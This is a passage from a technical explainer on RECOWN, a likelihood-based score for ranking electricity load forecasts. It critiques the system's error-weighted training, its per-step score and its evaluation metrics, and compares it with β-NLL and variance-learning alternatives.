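RECOWN avoids much of this by using only the general form of Whittle's result. Its leaves are Gaussians over single coefficients, but their means needn't be zero, and the network learns their variances from data instead of using the formula for S_k. A coefficient's real and imaginary parts may also be correlated, which Whittle's approximation rules out. This is useful for load. If the daily peak always comes at 3 PM but its height varies, the two parts of the once-a-day coefficient grow and shrink together.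 The sum nodes can represent dependence between waves and between windows.

The result is a flexible density model with Gaussian parts. No theorem guarantees that its likelihoods are accurate for load data, but sorting forecasts only requires the likelihoods to be in the right order.

### Why the score depends only on the context

A log-likelihood of a forecast sounds like the result of comparing the forecast with something. But the forecaster is a fixed function once training is over, so the same context always gives the same forecast. Write the forecast as ŷ = f(x) and the scoring model's density as q. Then

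log q(ŷ|x) = log q(f(x)|x)

and the right-hand side contains nothing but x. The score therefore can't separate the two substations described earlier, which had the same context but very different errors. The scoring model has no evidence about the outcome that the forecaster lacked.

The score can still be useful. The expected error of a forecast given its context (the *conditional risk*) also depends only on the context, and it is the best possible prediction of tomorrow's squared error from that context. RECOWN's likelihood is in effect a learned estimate of how difficult each context is for this particular forecaster. It can improve on the forecaster's own stated uncertainty if it learns during training which contexts have led to large errors. A network that maps the context directly to a predicted error could in principle produce the same ranking without computing any density.

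The forecaster produces only one forecast for a given context, so q has no real distribution of forecasts to learn. A scoring model with unlimited capacity, trained only to give the forecaster's outputs a high likelihood, could put an ever narrower spike on each one, and the heights of the spikes would give no information about error. RECOWN's scores are informative because the network's capacity is limited and because its training loss gives accurate forecasts more weight than inaccurate ones.

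A scoring model could use information that the forecaster lacks. If it received electricity prices, for example, it could flag the forecast for the wind farm in the earlier example on days when a shutdown is likely. In RECOWN, both models receive the same context, so the scoring model has no such advantage.

Unlike a plain estimate of difficulty, the density can rate several forecasts for the same context. This is useful when control-room staff correct a forecast by hand, because the result is no longer a function of the context. In the table of working days and holidays, someone who changed the swing from 20 to 8 would see the log-density fall from −4.50 to −13.34. That would be a reason to recheck the correction, but not proof of a mistake. RECOWN's scoring model learns from the forecaster's outputs, so a low density can simply mean that the correction differs from what the forecaster usually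 produces, and the correction may be right because of that difference.

In RECOWN the scoring model has no influence on the forecasts. Each training step first updates the forecaster to reduce its squared error, then holds it fixed while updating the scoring model. *Predictive Whittle networks for time series* (2022), which presents RECOWN's successor, also uses the likelihoods to guide the forecaster's training and reports more accurate forecasts. This may make low likelihoods a less reliable warning, because a forecaster trained to get high likelihoods will tend to produce forecasts that score well even when they are wrong.

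### A score for each time step

A single number can't show which part of a long forecast is doubtful. Thoma and colleagues therefore define a *log-likelihood ratio score* (LLRS) for each time step. The scoring model first computes the log-likelihood ℓ of one window of the forecast and marginalises the other windows, which the sum-product network can do exactly. The score then compares ℓ with the highest and lowest log-likelihoods in the training data, ℓ_max and ℓ_min:

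LLRS = √[(ℓ_max − w·ℓ) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)]

Here w is the bell-shaped window weight at the time step. The original formula multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 2, which doesn't change its value.

Suppose the training log-likelihoods range from −220 to −20, and w is 1, as it is in the middle of a window. A window with a log-likelihood of −70 scores √(50/200) = 0.5, and one with −420 scores √(400/200) ≈ 1.41. A score of 1 means the window is as unlikely as the least likely training example, and a score above 1 means it is less likely than all of them.

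The formula as printed goes wrong away from the middle of the window. If the bell has a width parameter of 0.5, w falls to 0.61 halfway to the edge and 0.14 at the edge. Multiplying a negative number by a weight below 1 brings it closer to zero, so −70 becomes −42 halfway out, and the score drops from 0.5 to 0.34. At the edge, −70 becomes −9.5, which is higher than the best training value, so the number under the square root is negative and the score is undefined.

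When the log-likelihoods are positive, as they can be for densities, the weight has the opposite effect. With a training range of 20 to 220, a window at 170 scores 0.5 in the middle and 0.99 at the edge. The sign of the log-likelihood therefore determines whether the edges of a window look safer or riskier than its centre, and that sign can change with the units. One remedy would be to score each window with w set to 1, then take a w-weighted average of the overlapping windows' scores at each time step.

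The training range also has to come from single windows. In the formula, ℓ_max and ℓ_min appear to be log-likelihoods of whole forecasts, which sum over several windows. If the best training forecast has four windows at −5 each, ℓ_max is −20, while an equally good single window has a log-likelihood of −5. The number under the square root is then negative even in the middle of the window.

The scale also depends heavily on the single worst training example. If one faulty meter lowers ℓ_min from −220 to −820, the window at −70 scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the window at −420 scores 0.71 instead of 1.41. The order of the windows stays the same, but an operator who checks everything above 1 would miss the window at −420.

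Thoma and colleagues present the score as a way to compute confidence intervals for the forecast over time, but it has no units, and a value of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a range of megawatts or to a probability. Its name comes from the likelihood-ratio test, which compares two models on the same data and has a known distribution under standard conditions. That distribution doesn't apply to the LLRS, which compares different forecasts under one model. The score's resolution is also limited, because a window on the power data covers a whole day and only w varies within it.

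### Forecasting far beyond the trained horizon

To test whether the LLRS rises with forecast error, Thoma and colleagues ran RECOWN over longer horizons than it was trained for, expecting its forecasts to become less accurate with time. On the power data, they trained it to forecast 5 days and ran it for 40. On the retail data, they trained it to forecast 8 weeks and ran it for 16.

In plots of one long forecast from each dataset, the LLRS goes up as the forecast moves away from the real values. These plots are the only evidence for the relationship. Thoma and colleagues don't report a figure for how closely the LLRS follows the error, and they don't compare it with any other score. Their results for sorting whole forecasts are more substantial, with numbers from the full test sets.

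Checking that the score rises with the error over time is also an easy test, because a count of the days since the forecast began would pass it too. A harder test would be to compare many forecasts at the same lead time, such as 20 days, and check whether those with higher scores had larger errors.

The reason the score rises is also unclear. The scoring model has a fixed number of leaves, and Thoma and colleagues don't explain how it covers a horizon eight times as long as the one it was trained on. If the system feeds its own forecasts back in as context, the later windows depend on contexts unlike any in the training data. The rise in the score might then reflect those unfamiliar contexts more than the forecast error.

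Yu, Ventola and colleagues (2022) published the code for the successor system, which was developed from RECOWN's code. They included a script and data for a long-range power forecast, so others can examine the power case, but removed the retail data because of a confidentiality agreement.

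## Training the scoring model with error-weighted likelihood

Ordinary maximum likelihood would teach RECOWN's scoring model to give high density to whatever the forecaster usually produces, accurate or not. Thoma and colleagues changed the training loss so that accurate forecasts count for more. For M training forecasts ŷ_i, made from contexts x_i, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ log q(ŷ_i|x_i) / SE_i²

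where q is the scoring model's density and SE_i is the squared error of forecast i. The real outcome affects only the weight, 1/SE_i². The scoring model therefore learns a skewed density of forecasts, not the density of outcomes.

A forecast with a squared error of 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and one with a squared error of 1 gets a weight of 1. Halving the error at every time step multiplies the weight by 16. Thoma and colleagues describe the weighting as an assumption that inaccurate forecasts occur less often than accurate ones. They square the squared error because the errors, sorted by size, rise very steeply towards the worst forecasts.

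Such steep weights make the scale of the data important. If the smallest and largest MISO nodes had the same percentage error, the smallest would get about 2.9 billion times the weight of the largest. Thoma and colleagues normalise both datasets to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which largely solves this problem if each series is normalised separately.

The weights also change during training, because RECOWN updates the forecaster and the scoring model in turn. When the forecaster's squared errors fall from about 1 to about 0.1, every weight grows about 100-fold. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect on the scoring model as multiplying the learning rate by 100. Dividing the weights by their running average would keep the step size stable.

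### What the scoring model learns from pooled contexts

Suppose the scoring model can't tell contexts apart, and forecasts come in a few types. Type j makes up a share f_j of the forecasts and has an average weight w_j, and the scoring model gives it probability q_j. The loss is then −Σ f_j w_j log q_j. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at

q_j = f_j w_j / Σ f_k w_k

where the sum in the denominator runs over all types. The learned probability is proportional to frequency times average weight. This follows from the log score being strictly proper, because the weights act like a change in how often each type occurs. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) describes weighted maximum likelihood in the same way, as maximising the expected log-likelihood under the reweighted distribution.

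For example, suppose 90% of forecasts are of type A, with a squared error of 1, and 10% are of type B, with a squared error of 0.1:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts | 90% | 10% |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Learned probability without weights | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Learned probability with weights 1/SE | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Learned probability with weights 1/SE² | 0.08 | 0.92 |

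Without weights, an operator who checked the least likely forecasts first would start with type B, the accurate ones. Dividing by the squared error barely corrects the order, and squaring that divisor makes type B eleven times as likely as type A.

Frequency still affects the learned probability, however. If type B made up only 0.5% of the forecasts, its learned probability would be 0.33, compared with 0.67 for type A, and the operator would again check the accurate forecasts first. Similarly, a public holiday that is easy to forecast could get a low likelihood because it occurs only once or twice a year.

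The average weight can also be higher for the type with the larger average error, because it depends mostly on the smallest errors. Suppose type C always has a squared error of 1, while type D has a squared error of 0.1 half the time and 10 the other half. Type D's average squared error is 5.05, but its average weight is about 50, compared with 1 for type C. If the two types are equally common, the scoring model gives type D a probability of 0.98. An operator who wants to avoid large errors would check type D first, but ranking forecasts by lowest likelihood puts type C first.

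### When the scoring model can tell contexts apart

RECOWN's scoring model does receive the context. Suppose the context reveals whether the forecast will be of type A or type B. The scoring model can then give a probability of 1 to whichever type the context indicates. This minimises the loss in each context, whether the weight there is 1 or 100. Both types therefore end up with a log-likelihood of 0, regardless of their weights.

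The same happens with the spikes that an unrestricted scoring model puts on continuous forecasts. If the spikes have a minimum width, they all reach the same height, whatever the weights.

This is a derivation for an idealised model, not an experimental result, and Thoma and colleagues don't include it. It implies that the weights can influence a fully trained scoring model only where the model has to compromise between contexts. A real network has to compromise because its capacity is limited and it tends to produce similar densities for similar contexts.

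As an example of such a compromise, suppose the scoring model is a single Gaussian that must cover both types of forecast. Type A forecasts are all 100 megawatts and type B forecasts are all 110, in the same proportions and with the same errors as before. Without weights, the best fit has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a log-density of −2.07 for type A and −6.52 for type B. With RECOWN's weights, the mean moves to 109.2 and the standard deviation to 2.75, which gives −7.49 for type A and −1.98 for type B. The accurate type B forecasts now score higher, but a forecast of 109 from a difficult context would also score high, just because it is close to 110.

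Example weights can also lose their effect in classification. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weighting some examples more heavily than others affected deep networks early in training, but the effect diminished with further training as long as the network could separate the training classes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation based on how gradient descent chooses among solutions that all fit the data.

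*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same contrast between limited and flexible models. A linear classifier that couldn't separate two overlapping classes assigned more test examples to the class with the higher weight, while a small neural network separated the classes perfectly regardless of the weights. On CIFAR-10 images, the weights again made a difference mainly early in training.

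These experiments concern class labels rather than densities, so they don't prove that RECOWN's weights lose their effect. They do suggest that the scoring model's size, its regularisation and when training stops could all change what its likelihoods mean. Thoma and colleagues tried three model sizes, with up to 3 million parameters on the power data, and the likelihood followed the error more closely in the larger models. They apparently didn't reach a size at which the weights stop working, if there is one.

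It is also possible that the weights contribute little at any size. Thoma and colleagues write that squaring the error helps the model learn a more meaningful likelihood, but they report no comparison with an unweighted loss or with weights of 1/SE. They trained the rival density model, a masked autoregressive flow, with the same weighted loss, so it doesn't provide an unweighted comparison either. The density from a model trained without weights might also fall as errors rise, if unusual contexts are hard for both the forecaster and the scoring model.

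One way to test this would be to train the same scoring model once without weights and once with the weights shuffled randomly among the forecasts. Shuffling keeps the few enormous weights that make training unstable, but removes the information about which forecasts were accurate. If the model trained with the real weights ranked new forecasts no better than the one trained with shuffled weights, its ranking would have to come from something other than that information.

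### Near-perfect forecasts and memorised outcomes

The weight 1/SE² has no upper limit. Suppose a batch of 100 forecasts has 99 with a squared error of 0.5 and one with a squared error of 0.005. The 99 have weights of 4 each, 396 in total, while the one accurate forecast has a weight of 40,000. It supplies 99% of the total weight, so the scoring model learns almost nothing from the rest of the batch.

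The problem is worst for short forecasts. For forecasts of a single hour with Gaussian errors, the mean of the weight 1/SE² is infinite because errors close to zero are too common. Among 1,000 such forecasts, the smallest error is typically about a thousandth of a standard deviation, which gives it about a trillion times the weight of an error of one standard deviation.

Longer forecasts are safer, because the total error is near zero only if the error at every hour is small. If the errors at all 144 steps of RECOWN's power forecast were independent and equally large on average, the weights would typically differ from their mean by only about a quarter. But a forecast that is too high at noon is usually too high at 1 PM too. If the errors behave like d independent Gaussian components of equal size, the weights have a finite mean only when d is above 4 and a finite variance only when d is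 above 8. A forecast that gets the shape of the day right and misses only its overall level effectively has one component.

A simple remedy is to add a constant c to the squared error, so that the weight becomes 1/(SE + c)² and can't exceed 1/c². Thoma and colleagues' published formula has no such constant. In the batch above, setting c to 0.1 would reduce the accurate forecast's share of the total weight from 99% to about 25%.

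Errors on the training data can also be misleading, because a forecaster with enough capacity memorises some of the outcomes and its errors on them are much smaller than they will be on new data. Suppose it has memorised a difficult context, with a squared error of 0.05 in training and 2 in use. An easy context that it hasn't memorised has a squared error of 0.2 in training and 0.3 in use. The weights are 400 for the difficult context and 25 for the easy one, so the loss favours the forecast that will do worse.

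RECOWN's alternating updates are prone to this problem because the forecaster has already learned from the outcomes that determine the weights. An operator with four years of data could instead train the forecaster on the first three and calculate the weights from its errors in the fourth. The forecaster would have less data to learn from, but the errors would resemble those it will make in use. Training several copies of the forecaster, each with a different year held out, would provide more such errors but require more computation.

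### Learning the expected error from real outcomes

A scoring model can learn the expected error without weights if it trains on the real outcomes. Keep the forecaster fixed, and let a second network read the context and output the variance v of a Gaussian centred on the forecast ŷ. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the outcome y is

½ log v + (y − ŷ)² / (2v)

The derivative of the loss with respect to v is (v − (y − ŷ)²) / (2v²). For a given context, this averages zero when v equals the expected squared error, so the optimal v is the conditional risk, in squared megawatts. This holds even if the outcomes aren't Gaussian.

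For the earlier forecast of 100 megawatts, where the true mean was 106, the best v is 61, which includes both the forecaster's mistake and the noise. The second network can find that mistake only if similar ones occurred in the training data.

When the contexts are distinguishable, types A and B get variances of 1 and 0.1, whatever their frequencies. Types C and D get 1 and 5.05, which ranks them correctly for an operator who wants to avoid large errors. If the network can't distinguish A from B, both get a variance of 0.91, the average over all the forecasts. More capacity therefore helps this scoring model assign the right variances, whereas in the idealised case it makes RECOWN's weights irrelevant. However, a network with more capacity can also memorise individual errors.

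The same method works for a forecast of d hours. If the network outputs a single variance v for the whole forecast, the loss is (d/2) log v + SE/(2v), where SE is the total squared error, and the best v is the expected total squared error divided by d. Ranking forecasts by v then ranks them by expected total squared error. The earlier conflict between the product and the sum of the hourly variances disappears, because there is only one variance. However, v doesn't show which hours are doubtful.

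Most forecasters of this kind, such as DeepAR, learn the mean and the variance together in one network. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) calls this the de facto standard for noise that varies with the input, and notes that it is known to tend to produce variances that are too small. One possible cause is that the network memorises outcomes, and using held-out errors would help here too.

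A model can also fit densities other than a Gaussian to outcomes. Sum-product networks belong to a larger family called probabilistic circuits. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2026) use these circuits to model the joint distribution of future values directly. Their model, CircuITS, handles several series with irregularly spaced readings. Its structure guarantees that the distribution for one series or time is consistent with the joint distribution for all of them. A model like this doesn't need error weights, because it learns how widely outcomes scatter from the outcomes themselves.

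*ProbPNN* (Heidrich, Phipps and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output its expected error separately from its forecast. One part of the loss is the absolute error of the forecast, and the other is the absolute difference between the predicted error ê and the actual squared error, |(ŷ − y)² − ê|. A factor on each part balances the two. The forecast and ê are then used as the mean and variance of a normal distribution. On more than 1,000 electricity and traffic series, ProbPNN produced better probabilistic forecasts than the other deep learning methods in the comparison.

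Minimising an absolute difference gives the median, not the mean, so ê tends towards the median squared error, which is about 45% of the variance for Gaussian errors. A distribution with ê as its variance would have a standard deviation about a third too small, and its nominal 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 73% of the time. The ranking would be unaffected if all the error distributions had the same shape. But a forecast with a squared error of 1 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise has a median squared error of 1 and a mean of 10.9. Maximising Gaussian likelihood fits the mean instead, although rare failures are hard to learn from under any loss.

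### Neglected regions and β-NLL

When one network learns both the mean and the variance, training it with Gaussian likelihood can make its forecasts worse. The gradient with respect to the mean is (ŷ − y)/v, so a large variance reduces the influence of an error. Early in training, the network fits some regions of the data before others. It then predicts a smaller variance in those regions, which gives their errors more influence and improves the fit there further. Elsewhere, it models large errors as noise by predicting a large variance, so it largely stops learning from them.

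Seitzer and colleagues showed this with a simple curve, 0.4 sin(2πx), plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve after 100,000 updates. A network trained on the same task with Gaussian likelihood still fitted the curve poorly after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser or the architecture didn't fix this.

The size of the imbalance explains the slow progress. On this curve, a model that predicts zero everywhere has an average squared error of about 0.08, while a perfect fit has an average squared error of 0.0001 because of the noise. If each variance matches the error in its region, a squared error in the well-fitted region counts 800 times as much as the same squared error in the poorly fitted region.

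Seitzer and colleagues correct the imbalance with a loss called *β-NLL*. They multiply each example's negative log-likelihood by v^β, for a β between 0 and 1, so the gradient for the mean becomes (ŷ − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. At 0.5, the error is divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance, which reduces the 800-fold imbalance to about 28-fold.

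The training program treats the weight v^β as a constant when it calculates gradients. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by changing the weight as well as by improving the fit, and the best variance would no longer equal the expected squared error. With the weight constant, an ideal network reaches the same mean and variance as under ordinary likelihood. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring progress with the original negative log-likelihood, because the weight's effect on the scale of the loss changes during training.

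β-NLL goes in the opposite direction from RECOWN's weights: it restores influence to cases with high predicted variance, while RECOWN reduces the influence of forecasts with large errors. The graph-based method SASF also uses weights that favour hard cases. RECOWN's weights change what its density means, because the density describes forecasts. In β-NLL the density describes outcomes, and the weights mainly change where a limited network makes its effort.

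In a simulated task where the network predicts how an object slides when an agent acts on it, training with β-NLL (β = 0.5) instead of ordinary likelihood reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and raised the average log-likelihood from 7.97 to 9.28. Seitzer and colleagues examined the cases that the ordinary loss had neglected and found physical interactions that were most important for the model to learn.

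Plain squared error did about as well in that task, at 0.0068. It was also statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate method on all 12 standard regression datasets, compared with 7 for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and 5 for ordinary Gaussian likelihood. Someone who only wants accurate point forecasts therefore has little reason to use either Gaussian loss. Student-t distributions generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL.

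These results support training the forecaster on squared error and leaving the scoring to a second model, as RECOWN does. Because the second network learns only the variance around fixed forecasts, training it can't make the forecasts worse. Having it output log v instead of v can also avoid a similar imbalance in learning the variance. The gradient becomes ½(1 − (y − ŷ)²/v), which depends only on the ratio of the squared error to the predicted variance, so an error twice as large as expected produces the same gradient at a noisy substation as at a quiet one.

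If a network fits a difficult substation poorly and predicts a large variance there, that variance is a correct warning to the operator, because the error will be large. The network's variances may therefore rank its forecasts well. But training with a different loss would have made some of the high-variance forecasts accurate, so good warnings aren't sufficient evidence of a good forecaster.

### Feeding the likelihood back into the forecaster

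RECOWN's scoring model is differentiable because it consists of sums, products and Gaussian densities, and its gradients show how to change a forecast to make it more likely. Thoma and colleagues suggested, as future work, using these gradients to improve the forecaster. *Predictive Whittle networks for time series* describes RECOWN's successor, which feeds the likelihoods back to the forecaster through a "Whittle forecasting loss".

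The simplest loss of this general kind is (y − ŷ)² − λ log q(ŷ|x), where λ sets how much the likelihood counts. Suppose q is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and the true mean of the outcome is μ. The best forecast is then

ŷ = (μ + κm) / (1 + κ), with κ = λ / (2s²)

The likelihood pulls the forecast away from the true mean towards the value the scoring model predicts. A forecaster with little data can benefit from this, because its own estimate of μ is noisy and m may be based on many similar contexts. The pull resembles other forms of regularisation, which add a small bias to reduce noise.

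On an unusual day, the same pull can hide an error. Suppose the true mean is 120 megawatts, but the scoring model predicts a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. A forecaster that has learned the true mean and doesn't use the likelihood issues 120, which has a log-density of −10.53. With λ at 50, κ is 1 and the forecast becomes 110. Its log-density rises to −4.53, which makes it look safer, but its expected squared error grows by 100.

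Repeated updates can amplify the effect, because the scoring model is trained on forecasts that it has already influenced. In an extreme case, the scoring model doesn't receive the context as input and fits one Gaussian to all the forecasts, weighting them equally. The true means vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. In each round, the forecaster fully minimises the combined loss, and then the scoring model fits the new forecasts.

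The forecasts move towards their common mean, so the Gaussian becomes narrower, which strengthens the pull in the next round. The forecasts can settle only at a standard deviation s that satisfies s + λ/(2s) = 10. With λ = 32, they settle at s = 8. With λ above 50, the equation has no solution, and the forecasts keep moving closer together until they are all the same. They then all have the same density, so sorting them by likelihood is no better than picking at random.

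This calculation uses a deliberately crude scoring model, not the one in *Predictive Whittle networks for time series*. A scoring model that used the context well would give high likelihood to different loads on different days, so the pull would do less harm. One could measure the harm by training the forecaster with and without the feedback, then comparing how well the likelihood ranks each version's errors on new data. Average accuracy isn't enough to measure this harm, because a forecaster can improve on ordinary days while its worst forecasts become harder to spot.

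## Measuring whether the score separates good forecasts from bad

Testing a warning score takes old forecasts whose outcomes have since arrived. Here are ten invented ones, sorted by the log-likelihood that a scoring model gave them, with the least likely and therefore most suspicious first:

| Forecast | Log-likelihood | Absolute error (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9.1 | 14 |
| B | −8.4 | 5 |
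| C | −7.9 | 20 |
| D | −7.0 | 8 |
| E | −6.2 | 3 |
| F | −5.8 | 7 |
| G | −5.1 | 6 |
| H | −4.6 | 1 |
| I | −4.0 | 4 |
| J | −3.7 | 2 |

The average error is 7 megawatts. The score is clearly informative, but it also makes mistakes, such as placing B above C.

### Capture rate and precision

Suppose the operator regards the worst two forecasts, C and A, as bad. The *capture rate* is the share of bad forecasts that are flagged for checking. *Precision* is the share of flagged forecasts that are bad. Checking the two least likely forecasts, A and B, finds one of the two bad ones, so both measures are 50%. They are always equal when the number of checks equals the number of bad forecasts. Checking a third forecast, C, raises the capture rate to 100% and precision to 67%.

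The baseline is checking forecasts at random, which on average gives a capture rate equal to the share of forecasts checked. Its average precision equals the share of forecasts that are bad, so high precision is harder to reach when bad forecasts are rare. Here, two random checks would average 20% on both measures.

### Rank correlation

Capture rate and precision ignore the order among the forecasts that weren't flagged. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. Rank the forecasts once by suspicion and once by error, and let d be the difference between a forecast's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation for n forecasts is

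ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Forecast B ranks second by suspicion and sixth by error, so its d² is 16. The ten d² values add up to 48, which gives a correlation of 0.71. A perfect order would give 1, and random scores would give 0 on average. With ten forecasts, however, the correlation from random scores has a standard deviation of 0.33, so 0.71 is only about two standard deviations above that average.

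### The risk-coverage curve

An operator who can withhold doubtful forecasts will want to know how accurate the remaining ones are. The share of forecasts issued is the *coverage*, and their average error is the *selective risk*. Withholding the least likely forecasts one by one and plotting the selective risk at each step produces the *risk-coverage curve*:

| Coverage | Withholding by likelihood | Perfect order | Random order, on average |
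|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 90% | 6.22 | 5.56 | 7.00 |
| 80% | 6.38 | 4.50 | 7.00 |
| 70% | 4.43 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 7.00 |

The selective risk rises as coverage falls from 90% to 80% because the withheld forecast, B, was better than average. The perfect order, often called the *oracle*, withholds the forecasts with the largest actual errors first.

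Averaging each curve over all ten coverage levels gives the area under it: 4.24 megawatts for the likelihood, 3.46 for the oracle and 7.00 for random withholding. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets this area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random. It also proves that, for classifiers, ranking by conditional risk is best at every coverage level, even if the classifier is poor.

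The raw area can't be used to compare scores across forecasters, because halving every error halves the area without changing the order of the forecasts. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a relative area, which is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random rejection. For the ten forecasts, the relative area is (4.24 − 3.46) / (7.00 − 3.46) = 0.22.

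Another version plots the average error against the share of forecasts removed and takes the area between this curve and the oracle's. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) calls this the area under the sparsification error curve. Here, the area is 0.79 megawatts, or 0.11 after dividing by the average error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that this measure penalises misplaced large errors more heavily than Spearman's correlation does. If C's error were 200 megawatts instead of 20, the correlation would still be 0.71, but the area would grow to 5.04 megawatts, or 0.20 after division.

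The area also depends heavily on the errors of the forecasts scored as safest. J's error is included in the average at all ten coverage levels, and at the last level J is the only forecast left. An extra megawatt of error would raise the area by 0.29 megawatts if it were in J, but by only 0.01 if it were in A. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the measure for giving too much weight to confident failures. For an operator with time to check two forecasts, the capture rate at two checks is more informative than the area.

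All of these measures depend only on how the score orders the forecasts, so adding 2 to every log-likelihood or doubling every one would leave the measures unchanged. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) splits a classifier's gap to the oracle into five sources of error and likewise concludes that calibration alone can't fix a wrong order.

### Why no score can match the oracle

The oracle uses the outcomes, so a score that falls short of it may still be the best possible without them. If two forecasts have Gaussian errors and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, someone who knew this would rank the wider one as riskier, but it would have the larger error only about 70% of the time. If all forecasts had the same error distribution, even a perfect model of the world would get a relative area of about 1, the same as random rejection.

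*Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) proposes a more realistic reference for scores that are standard deviations. It replaces the real errors with random draws from distributions with the stated standard deviations. The resulting curve, with its confidence interval, indicates how well the score would do if those standard deviations were right. RECOWN's likelihoods aren't standard deviations of the error, so this reference doesn't apply to them directly.

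### How many bad forecasts RECOWN found

Thoma and colleagues sorted their power and retail forecasts by likelihood. The power data come from the public transparency platform of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Each power forecast runs from noon to midnight of the following day. The retail data span two years.

On the power data, the 5% of forecasts with the lowest likelihood included 75% of the 5% with the largest errors. The lowest 10% included 98.5% of them. In a batch of 1,000 forecasts, 50 of which are in the worst 5%, that means:

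| Forecasts checked | Worst 50 found | Found by random checks | Worst 50 missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 least likely | 37 or 38 | 2 or 3 | 12 or 13 | 75% |
| 100 least likely | 49 | 5 | 1 | 49% |

Checking the second 50 forecasts finds about 12 more of the worst ones, nearly five times as many as checking 50 at random would. An operator with 5,000 forecasts may have time to check only twenty. If precision among the twenty least likely forecasts were the same as in the lowest 5%, 15 of them would be bad, but Thoma and colleagues don't report capture rates for such a short list.

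They don't give the size of the test set either, but a capture rate that rounds to 98.5% requires at least 65 bad forecasts, so the test set must have had about 1,300 forecasts or more. If the forecasts' errors were independent, the 75% would have a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points. The errors probably aren't independent, because forecasts made on successive days share most of their 14-day context.

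Ranking a whole test set at once can also catch more bad forecasts than ranking each day's forecasts separately. If the 1,000 forecasts were made at 20 a day for 50 days, and the worst 50 all fell on ten holidays, five on each, sorting all 1,000 together could put those 50 at the top. An operator who checked one forecast a day would also make 50 checks but could find at most ten of them. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) makes a related distinction. It treats results from thresholds set on the test data as a diagnosis of the ranking, and uses earlier validation data to set the thresholds intended for practical use.

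For the retail data, Thoma and colleagues provide plots but no capture rates. In the plots for both datasets, the likelihood falls as the error rises. But the plotted likelihood is a moving average over 12 forecasts, which shrinks the scatter to less than a third of its size if the scatter is independent from one forecast to the next. The plots therefore show the trend well, but not how often the score is wrong about an individual forecast.

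### RECOWN's correlation error

The numbers that cover both datasets use a measure that Thoma and colleagues devised, the *correlation error*. It puts each forecast's squared error and log-likelihood on scales from 0 to 1:

e = √[(SE − SE_min) / (SE_max − SE_min)]

s = √[(ℓ_max − ℓ) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)]

The most accurate forecast in the test set has e = 0 and the least accurate has e = 1. Likewise, s is 0 for the most likely forecast and 1 for the least likely. The correlation error is the average of (e − s)², so lower is better.

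They computed it for RECOWN at three sizes, for a version with a masked autoregressive flow in place of the sum-product network, and for versions of both that score the original readings instead of the Fourier coefficients:

| Data and model size | Parameters | RECOWN | RECOWN on readings | Flow | Flow on readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, small | 300,000 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
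| Power, medium | 900,000 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| Power, large | 3 million | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| Retail, small | 30,000 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Retail, medium | 70,000 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Retail, large | 200,000 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

Fourier coefficients gave a lower correlation error than readings in every comparison except one, RECOWN's medium model on the retail data. The improvement was largest for the flow on the power data. The evidence for sum-product networks over flows is weaker. RECOWN was better at small sizes, but the large flow matched it on the power data and beat it on the retail data. Thoma and colleagues' conclusion that the sum-product network is superior rests on the smaller models' results, the network's lower sensitivity to training settings and the range of probabilities it can calculate. Differences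 of a few thousandths are hard to interpret because the table has no repeated training runs.

The correlation error is also a flawed measure of ranking because it depends on the most extreme values in the test set. For the ten forecasts at the start of this section, using their squared errors, it is 0.131. Lowering A's log-likelihood from −9.1 to −100 reduces it to 0.087, although the forecasts stay in the same order and the operator would find the same bad ones. It falls because the extreme value pushes the other nine forecasts towards s = 0, and most of their errors are small too.

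*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary correlation in image classification. Transforming a score can change its correlation with errors without changing how it orders the images. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, a score with a correlation of 0.497 ranked errors less well than one with a correlation of 0.353.

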